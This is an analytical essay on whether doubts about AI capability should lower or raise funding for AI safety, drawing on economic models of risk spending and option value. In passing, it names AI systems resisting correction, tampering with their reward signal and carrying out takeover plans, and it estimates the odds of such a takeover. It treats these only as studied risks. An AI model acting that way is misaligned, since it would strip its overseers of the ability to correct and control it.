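# Should doubts about AI capability lower or raise the priority of AI safety work?

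## What is being doubted, and what counts as safety work

AI safety is research, engineering and policy aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. The harms range from ordinary accidents, such as a vision system misreading a road sign in the rain, to catastrophes in which people lose control of machines more capable than they are. Companies, governments, universities and charities pay for this work, and they have long disagreed about how much is needed. Some of the disagreement comes from values and politics, and a good deal comes from different views of how capable AI is or soon will be.

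Risk advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing one deserves high priority, usually expect very capable systems. Many of their opponents answer that AI is less capable than claimed, so safety work matters less. Other people also think AI is less capable than claimed, but argue that safety work matters more if hospitals and software firms rely on it anyway. The two groups often doubt different things about AI.

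### Four doubts

Doubt about the ceiling is the belief that present methods will not produce AI that matches people across most tasks. Its best-known holder is probably Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start AMI Labs. LeCun thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He explained why in Seoul in October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A language model produces text by predicting the next likely word. That works well for code and mathematics, where the sequences are fairly predictable, but most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. LeCun argues that this is why nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

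LeCun also has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). But the Seoul argument is only about language models. AMI Labs is building "world models", systems that learn physical regularities and predict the results of actions, and LeCun expects them to drive the next phase of AI. Someone who believed all of this would have reason to worry less about language models, but would still have to ask what happens if world models succeed.

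Doubt about dates is the belief that such AI is possible but many years away. In April 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said they expected it in 2045 or later. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They also thought it implausible that there would be an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI. Yet they were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two, and they had just founded a startup to automate all work.

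Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to the reverse. They hold doubt about effects, the belief that institutions and adoption will make AI's effects slow, whatever it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told readers who had warmed to this view after a disappointing release, OpenAI's GPT-5, that they had misunderstood it. Impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", they wrote, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. (They have some doubt about the ceiling as well, since they call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.)

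The guide also distinguishes Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument from their safety argument, which matters for the disputed inference. The economic argument is that better models do not remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that doing so does not look especially hard. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the two arguments barely overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. A manager who agrees that AI will spread slowly through the economy therefore still needs a separate reason to think it safe.

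The remaining kind of doubt is about reliability, the belief that systems which do well on average will keep failing in ways that matter. It is common among people who have to check the output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software work at 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted AI coding agents, a larger share of code updates needed revision and reviews took longer. An engineer who reviews that code can think the agents are brilliant and still not trust them to work unsupervised.

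People can also think poorly of today's AI systems and still expect far more advanced ones very soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, AI better than the best people at everything, by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he called current AIs "worse than humans at almost everything". He noted that GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but cannot do a video editor's job.

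### What safety work covers

Much safety work has nothing to do with superintelligence. Robustness research aims to keep systems working when their inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile. Incident reporting collects accounts of failures in deployed systems so that other operators can avoid them, as aviation authorities do with crashes and near misses. Alignment research addresses misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Catastrophe policy concerns the most powerful systems, and includes limits on who may build them and plans for an emergency involving one.

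Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the research literature to see how much of it addresses each kind of risk. They searched two large databases for AI papers that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and followed the references of eleven influential papers. They screened nearly 2,800 candidates down to 383 and sorted those by the kind of risk they addressed.

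The largest group deals with noise and outliers, where classifiers that work on clean data fail because labels are wrong or images are corrupted. The second largest deals with lack of monitoring and includes attempts to understand what happens inside "black-box" models. The next groups, in descending order of size, cover systems built to the wrong specification, lack of control over what a system pursues, agents that do damage while learning by trial and error, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contains the topics that outsiders tend to associate with the whole field, such as agents that rewrite their own code, resist correction or tamper with their own reward signal. It also includes the papers that directly discuss existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

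The methods are mostly from engineering. In the largest category of papers, researchers propose an algorithm and test it on data. About a tenth of the papers offer algorithms with mathematical proofs, often with no experiments.

These proportions are a poor guide to the field in 2026. The search closed on 1 November 2023. Because it favored peer-reviewed work, it missed much of what AI companies publish and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where many risk advocates discuss their research. Including those sources would surely have added more work on catastrophe. But the work on noisy data would still be there, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to show that the field is broad. They worry that when people equate safety with existential risk, those who reject the predictions of catastrophe will resist safety measures of every kind.

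The argument that doubts about AI capability should lower the priority of safety work is weak where the doubts don't apply to the work in question. Someone convinced that language models will never match people has a reason to discount papers on containing a superintelligence, but that conviction has no bearing on whether a hospital's image classifier fails on scans from a new machine.

### What "priority" can mean

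"Matters less" can mean several things, even when it is clear which safety work is being discussed. It may refer to the total amount spent on safety or to safety's share of all AI spending, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on AI one year, including $50 million on safety, and $4 billion the next, including $100 million on safety. Its safety budget has doubled while safety's share has halved from 5% to 2.5%, so a risk advocate and a skeptic could each correctly cite a different figure.

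Priority may also refer to order in time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord relays the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that, before ChatGPT, people with "long" timelines saw no sign of AGI within thirty years and concluded that work on controlling it was premature. That view is compatible with spending a great deal on the work later. People with "short" timelines expected AGI in something like ten to twenty years and wanted to start at once because preparation might take that long.

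Finally, doubt can change the mix of projects people favor. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will set the pace of the effects. They want a broad portfolio of defenses in which alignment is one part and resilience, society's ability to limit and recover from harm, is central, and they are founding a research organization to pursue it. Their doubt about effects has changed which work they favor, but there is no sign that it has reduced how much work they want done.

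### Which doubts are still live in December 2026

Some of the older doubts no longer hold. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. The economist Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan, for *AI boosts worker productivity*, that software developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. In a conversation published by the forecasting organization Epoch AI, Erdil conceded having been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics and about the revenue of the leading companies. LeCun, in his current argument, accepts that language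 models are good at code and mathematics.

Doubt about the upper limit of AI capability has therefore shifted to work whose answers nobody can quickly check. Patel quotes Ord as saying there is very little evidence so far that AI systems can ask powerful mathematical questions, as opposed to proving things. Kapoor and Bommasani's group sees "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. When the group had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. Doubt about reliability also remains, since nobody can infer from a correct proof how often the same model will mishandle an invoice.

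The argument over dates is now largely about whether AI research resembles mathematics. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. The November essay predicts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least equal to the best experts in every field by 2030. The reasoning is roughly that AI is strongest on well-defined problems with checkable answers. That is a real limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians care more about new concepts than about lists of settled conjectures. AI companies care mainly about whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which they can measure, so patient trial and error works well for them. Automated research would then fit years of progress into one year.

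Patel has some evidence that the process has begun. METR, an independent evaluation organization, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mainly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures concern speed at one company. Whether the speed-up will feed on itself is a separate question, and Erdil doubts that it will.

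In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*. They disagree about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AIs use a fixed stock of computing power ever more efficiently to build better AIs, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also takes very near dates seriously. He sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

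Erdil is therefore the skeptic about dates in this group, though it now takes little skepticism to be one. Full automation in 2040 is fourteen years away, which would have been a short timeline and a reason to start preparing in the usage Toner described. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that the world needs a workable plan in either case. They disagreed about sequencing, and Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development.

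Doubt about AI's effects has the best data behind it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose AI use went undetected. With all generations of tools adopted, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and finished releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

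Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. In their model each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before, $X$, with the human effort at that stage, $H$. A standard formula for such a combination is

$$Y = \left[aX^{\rho} + (1-a)H^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where $Y$ is the stage's output, $a$ is the weight on $X$, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. They estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. Take equal weights, purely for illustration, and start with $X$, $H$ and $Y$ all at 1. If AI then supplies unlimited code, the term in $X$ vanishes and $Y$ climbs to the cube root of 2, about 1.26. An infinite amount of code buys 26% more output, because the same people still have to review it.

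Chen and Stratton acknowledge that they could judge software quality only indirectly, that they did not see software companies write for internal use, and that other industries may differ. Their estimate also describes firms where people did the reviewing. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, and the cap in the formula no longer applies once $H$ is not human. A firm that has one agent review another agent's code would release updates faster, but it would also remove people from the stage where reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied were sending back a larger share of updates.

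## When doubt about capability lowers the case for safety work

Most people who go from "AI is overhyped" to "AI safety matters less" do it in one sentence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper about arguments for existential risk from AI, is more careful. It suggests that doubts about such threats may make it "relatively more attractive to address other causes", such as poverty, global health and climate change. Getting from there to a smaller safety budget takes four premises:

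1. Only highly capable AI could cause the harm that the safety work aims to prevent.
2. The doubt makes such AI less likely in the period that matters.
3. The doubt does not also make the work more valuable in some way that offsets the loss.
4. The work's remaining value is too small to justify what people now spend on it.

People often leave out the last premise. Without it, the conclusion is only that a skeptic should want less safety work than a risk advocate does, and the skeptic might still want far more than is done now.

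### Harm from narrow skills

Some harms require something like AGI. A system that cannot plan, persuade, program and handle money is unlikely to outmaneuver people trying to switch it off. Even Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article addressed to AGI skeptics, concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. But a model with strong biological skills could help a malicious expert develop a new weapon even if it were hopeless at everything else, and the same goes for hacking. If progress stays as uneven as it has been, Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere.

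Doubt that AI will ever match people across most tasks doesn't weaken the case for work on risks that less capable AI could pose. Doubt about when AI will gain new skills weakens the case only where a risk depends on skills that models still lack.

Doubt about reliability weakens the case for safety work less than it might seem to, because attackers can often fail many times and still succeed. Suppose a hacking tool fails 99 times in 100. No hospital would buy a diagnostic tool with that failure rate. But a hacker who can try the hacking tool on 300 independent targets with almost no effort or expense has about a 95% chance of breaking into at least one, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. Unreliability reduces the risk of biological attacks more, because each failed attempt uses up time and materials and may attract the police.

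Doubt about AI's effects rests on how slowly hospitals, banks and factories reorganize around a new technology. That reasoning applies less to a criminal gang, which has less to reorganize. It is unclear how much this difference matters, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point to a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI.

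The best reply to the worry about narrow skills comes from the same essay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. They say that whatever works against bioterrorists now, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against those who use AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a similar but more general argument. If AI can endanger humanity only through human frailty, then reducing that frailty reduces the danger. Since there are good reasons to reduce it anyway, there is little need to devote significant resources to AI takeover scenarios.

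That last step, which the paper describes as open to debate, is the weak one. Having a reason to do something doesn't guarantee doing enough of it. If AI doubles the number of people able to attempt an attack, controls on laboratory equipment that were once adequate may no longer be, and somebody has to pay for stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that the money should go to controlling materials rather than models. That would change the kind of safety work people do without showing that they need less of it.

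The economist Joshua Gans reaches a similar position from a different doubt in *I think we will be ok*. He thinks people will find a superintelligence too valuable to threaten, so it would have no reason to kill them. He still wants more attention given to malicious people, who will be able to use AI to do harm well before any superintelligence exists.

### How far each doubt lowers the odds

For harms that do need high capability, the size of the drop in probability matters, and it varies a good deal between the doubts.

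People who doubt how far AI can advance are making a claim about present methods. Someone might see a 40% chance that language models will lead to dangerous AI within twenty years, a 10% chance that some other method will get there first, and a 50% chance that nothing will. If this person became certain that language models are a dead end, their probability of dangerous AI would fall sharply, from 50% to about 17% (10 of the remaining 60 percentage points), but not to zero. The remaining risk would be higher if investors responded by moving their money to other methods, as LeCun's backers already have.

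Whether doubt about timelines lowers the case for safety work depends on how distant the expected dates are. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, recorded two speakers who thought a distant timeline made the risk less urgent. If the danger is centuries away, present actions are unlikely to influence it, and future people will be better placed to act. That argument is good for a danger centuries away, but it does not apply to Erdil, who doubts the nearest dates but does not rule out a software-only singularity within three years, since a late median estimate can still leave a substantial chance of early arrival.

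Doubt about AI reliability lowers the estimated odds of a takeover, because a takeover presumably needs a long plan. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, completes a hundred-step plan only 37% of the time. But at 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. This protection would therefore weaken if error rates fell much below their current level, or if systems learned to notice their own errors.

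Doubt about AI's effects does not make high capability less likely. A skeptic who uses this doubt to argue for giving safety work lower priority therefore needs a different premise, that capable AI will not reach positions where it could do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor claim this. They expect organizations to demand reliable performance in minor roles before trusting a system with consequential decisions. This is a prediction about how managers will behave, and it should be checked against the history of deployed systems.

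### When doubt makes the work more valuable

An unreliable system is less dangerous when everyone knows it is unreliable, because nobody will then put it in charge of anything important. Suppose a hospital believes its AI misses one tumor in a hundred and therefore stops paying a second radiologist to check the scans. If the AI actually misses five in a hundred, a skeptic who suspects this has more reason than the hospital's managers to want testing and monitoring. Recorded accidents and Gary Marcus's argument about mediocre AI concern this kind of misplaced trust. Such trust is a reason to value evaluation and monitoring more highly, but not research on containing a superintelligence.

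Doubt about AI's effects can also lower the case for safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and concentrated power become far more important than catastrophic ones.

Slow progress can also raise the value of safety work by giving it more time to succeed. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, risk builds up with every month that a given level of capability is in use, and also with every gain in capability, however quickly it comes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks. If capability research slows down, more safety knowledge exists by the time each new level arrives, but the world also spends more months exposed at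 each level, and customers wait longer for better models. Slower progress therefore makes people safer only if knowledge accumulates fast enough to outweigh the extra exposure.

Gan's simulations also bear on how quickly the value of safety work falls as risk falls. If the chance of catastrophe without extra safety work is 75%, a program that spends heavily on safety early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the program cuts it to 14%. So a third of the risk gives nearly half of the benefit, 11 percentage points against 24. The reason is in the way danger adds up. If $H$ is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is

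$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

and the program cuts $H$ roughly in half in both cases. When $H$ is very large, half of it is still enough to make catastrophe likely. Gan's percentages are assumptions chosen for a scenario, but the pattern would hold in any model where hazards add up in this way. A skeptic who expects capable AI and thinks it only moderately dangerous may therefore have nearly as much reason to fund safety work as someone who thinks it very dangerous.

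### Lower is not the same as low

The calculation is simpler when people disagree about whether dangerous AI will arrive at all. Let $p$ be the probability that it arrives in the period that matters. Let $d$ be the amount by which a piece of safety work would reduce the chance of a catastrophe if it did, and $L$ the loss from that catastrophe in dollars. The expected benefit of the work is $p \times d \times L$, and the work is worth its cost $C$ whenever

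$$p > \frac{C}{d \times L}$$

Suppose one person puts $p$ at 60% and another at 5%, and they agree about everything else. The expected benefit is then one-twelfth as large for the second person. A hypothetical program costs $1 billion and would reduce, by one in a thousand, the chance of a disaster that kills ten million Americans. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess regulations, so $L$ is $100 trillion and $d \times L$ is $100 billion. The program is worth $60 billion to the first person and $5 billion to the second. Both should fund it and any others like it. A skeptic should refuse only if they put $p$ below 1%.

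Slower progress could narrow the gap. If the skeptic thinks the extra years make the program three times as likely to work, its value to the skeptic is a quarter of its value to the believer, instead of a twelfth.

Even a program that is worth its cost can be a poor choice if the money would do more good elsewhere. The believer expects the $1 billion to save 6,000 lives, at about $170,000 each. The skeptic expects it to save 500, at $2 million each. US regulators would accept either cost, but a charity that can spend its money anywhere in the world might not. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) raised this objection, pointing out that global health programs save lives far more cheaply. Doubt about capability weakens the case for safety work most in comparisons with other causes, because it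 lowers the expected benefit of safety work but not of the rival programs.

The same post put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. That figure depends on what counts as safety spending, and companies surely spent more than that on making their products work properly. For comparison, private AI investment in the United States alone was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

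### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The most thorough attempt to quantify the fourth premise is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones was struck by the response to Covid-19, in which the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

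In the model, a representative person has an income $y$, spends $x$ of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of $T$ years, AI either kills everyone or never threatens anyone again. The person chooses $x$ to maximize

$$u(y-x) + \left(1-\delta(x)\right)\beta V, \qquad \delta(x) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi e^{-\alpha x}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the satisfaction from consumption now, $V$ is the value of the rest of the person's life, and $\beta$ discounts the future. $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending. Spending can remove at most a fraction $\varphi$ of that risk, and $\alpha$ measures how effective the spending is.

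In the baseline case $\delta_0$ is 1%, half of it is removable, and $T$ is ten years. A full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Case | Best spending (% of GDP per year) | Risk that remains (%) |
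|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

In the earlier example, the believer puts the chance of dangerous AI at 60% and the skeptic at 5%. Suppose that such an AI, if it arrives and nobody has prepared, has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Then $\delta_0$ is 6% for the believer and 0.5% for the skeptic. Solving Jones's equation gives spending of about 34% of GDP for the believer and 8.3% for the skeptic (the second row of the table). The skeptic's estimate of the risk is one-twelfth of the believer's, but the skeptic would still spend about a quarter as much, which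 is more than was spent on the response to Covid.

Doubt about when the danger will arrive has a mixed effect. In Jones's model, moving the danger from ten years away to twenty cuts the best annual spending by about a third but raises the total over the whole period from roughly 1.6 years' worth of GDP to 2. Jones assumes that the risk is the same size whenever it arrives. He also assumes that the person in the model spends at a constant rate, so the model can't be used to decide whether to start now or later.

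The model does have a point at which spending stops paying. Jones shows that it is best to spend nothing when

$$\xi T \times W < 1$$

where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and $W$ is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline the left side is 3. It falls below 1 when the initial risk drops under a third of 1%, or under about a quarter of 1% without the rounding in this version of the formula. For the skeptic who sees a 10% chance of extinction if dangerous AI arrives, the chance of its arriving within the decade would have to be below about 2.5%.

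Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between those amounts in fewer than 2%. In this model, moderate doubt about capability therefore matters less than one might expect, but doubt strong enough to cross the threshold removes the case for spending.

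How far should anyone trust these figures? The weakest input is the effectiveness of the money. Nobody has data on what a year's GDP would do to the risk from AI. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, observes that it was much clearer what to spend money on during the pandemic. He also puts all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's baseline would mean spending some sixteen times as much on safety as on AI itself. It is hard to imagine what the money would buy. (Lashkari puts US spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.)

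The formula for $\delta(x)$ also has a flaw that works in the other direction. Under it, each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, so there are no especially cheap projects to do first. The best few hundred million dollars' worth of research is probably far more effective per dollar than the average of a program costing trillions, so it could be worth funding well below Jones's threshold.

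Jones does not insist on the large numbers. In slides from August 2025, he said that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, was straightforward to justify. In Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, he said he could not name the right amount but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses asteroids to question whether people value protection from extinction as highly as Jones assumes. On a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on planetary defense, which lowered the chance of an impact that destroys the country by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million Americans, that is roughly 4,000 expected lives saved, at $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million.

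Chevalier calls Jones's core conclusion seemingly incontrovertible, but her number, which values lives at a tenth as much, would overturn his baseline result. The left side of the stopping condition would fall from 3 to 0.3, and the best spending on a 1% risk would be zero. Whether to use her number depends on why governments spend so little on asteroids. If people mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths, the low figure is right. If people misjudge small probabilities, or each country hopes another will pay, then governments are underspending on asteroids too. Chevalier leaves both explanations open, but she notes that 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's top priority, which makes indifference less likely.

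### "Even 1% is enough"

Many risk advocates answer doubts about capability by saying that a small chance is enough to justify safety work. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. Because people should not neglect a credible near-term risk of that kind, he concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar view in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using an economic model in which a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk of extinction.

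Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, while the economists' 1% is the chance that everyone dies. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and then a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction is 0.1%, a level at which the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero. It would therefore be a mistake to combine Chappell's probability with the economists' budget. Chappell asks only for investigation and precaution, which cost much less than a tenth of the economy.

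Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting any such number into policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways of justifying a probability. Car insurers count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical model and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance. The third way is personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among specialist forecasters.

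A forecaster's track record cannot show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

The differences greatly affect how much spending is justified. If the risk is spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the specialists' median is about 0.05% per decade and the AI experts' is about 0.4%. With Jones's other baseline values, the first figure justifies spending nothing and the second justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that two poorly supported guesses can lead to completely different policies.

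The implications are less clear. Aryeh Englander, replying to the essay, asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a serious argument against licensing or halting AI development, but it has little force against funding research, which restricts nobody. Although they reject the 1%, they ask in their Knight essay for more funding for research on AI's risks.

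Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends putting numbers on risks. She argues that people who call a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" are also making a forecast, but one too vague to check. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on the site Metaculus, where Hickman works, put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions that it would not happen. This shows that forecasts can be useful for unusual events, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction, because countries have invaded each other many times and the Ukraine question had an answer within weeks. Her point about "negligible" still holds, because a government that decides to spend nothing has acted as if the risk were below some threshold, whether or not it wrote the threshold down.

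Lashkari also mentions that a cautious decision maker without a trustworthy probability can consider every plausible value and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. For research funding, the worst case is normally the highest plausible risk, so under this rule ignorance is a reason to spend more. The rule is less clear about restrictions, because one plausible worst case is that they concentrate power and backfire.

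The other main objection is that the same argument would justify absurd conclusions. In "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of receiving it outweighs the loss. Anyone who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes has to hand over the wallet. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same logic in claims that extinction should always come first because it would prevent all future lives. Shulman and Thornley, who support more spending on catastrophes, agree that this reasoning goes too far. It would require governments to reduce the risk of extinction even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices, and they think no democratic government could adopt it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending, without appealing to the distant future.

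Jones's model is protected in the same way. It counts only people now alive, values their lives at the figure regulators already use, and yields no recommended spending when the probability is small enough. Chappell distinguishes existential risk from a mugging by credibility. The size of the reward a mugger promises is itself a reason to think the promise proportionately less likely to be true, whereas Chappell finds the astronomical stakes of existential risk much more believable.

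*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) proposes a more practical test. Before acting on a small chance of an enormous loss, people need a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the loss, and a search for other dangers with a similar or higher expected loss. Jones supplies the upper bound by leaving out future generations, but Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has the lower bound. The search for other dangers is a problem for anyone who treats a 1% chance as decisive, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may pass the same test, and preventing them may require the same money.

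## Models of acting now or waiting to learn more

The calculations so far assume that safety work is funded now or never. Many skeptics would rather wait for better evidence about what AI can do, which is sensible if that evidence arrives in time to use it. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about forests and pollution.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

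*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered decisions that nobody can undo, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now, or leave it standing and decide again in twenty years. Farmland yields benefits of 50 in each period. The forest yields 40 in the first period and then, with equal odds, either 100 or 10, depending on whether biologists find anything valuable in it. Clearing now is worth 100. Leaving the forest for good is worth 95 on average (40 plus 55), so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors clearing. But a government that waits can keep the forest if the biologists find something and clear it if they don't. The second period is then worth either 100 or 50, an average of 75, and adding the 40 from the first period brings the total to 115.

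The gap between 75 and 55 is the option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. In general it is

$$E[\max(D,V)] - \max(E[D],\,E[V])$$

where $D$ and $V$ are the later values of developing and preserving, and $E$ averages over the possible outcomes. It is never negative. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the same idea for companies deciding when to build a factory, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. If nothing will resolve the ignorance, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, delay gains nothing.

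Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to irreversibility. A skeptic may say that nobody can recover money spent on safety research, whereas unspent money can still go to malaria programs if AI progress stalls. A risk advocate may reply that losing control of AI would be much harder to reverse than a spending decision, and that a government that trains no inspectors gives up the option of inspecting AI systems.

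*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) shows how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. In one example, a policy that ends emissions of a long-lasting pollutant has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors adopting it by $0.5 billion. Society could instead wait ten years to learn whether the pollutant is 50% less or 50% more harmful than expected, and adopt the policy only if it is more harmful. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion in policy costs and allows $1.24 billion of extra damage, so it is slightly better than acting now. But if the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, the extra damage rises to $1.49 billion, and acting now is better.

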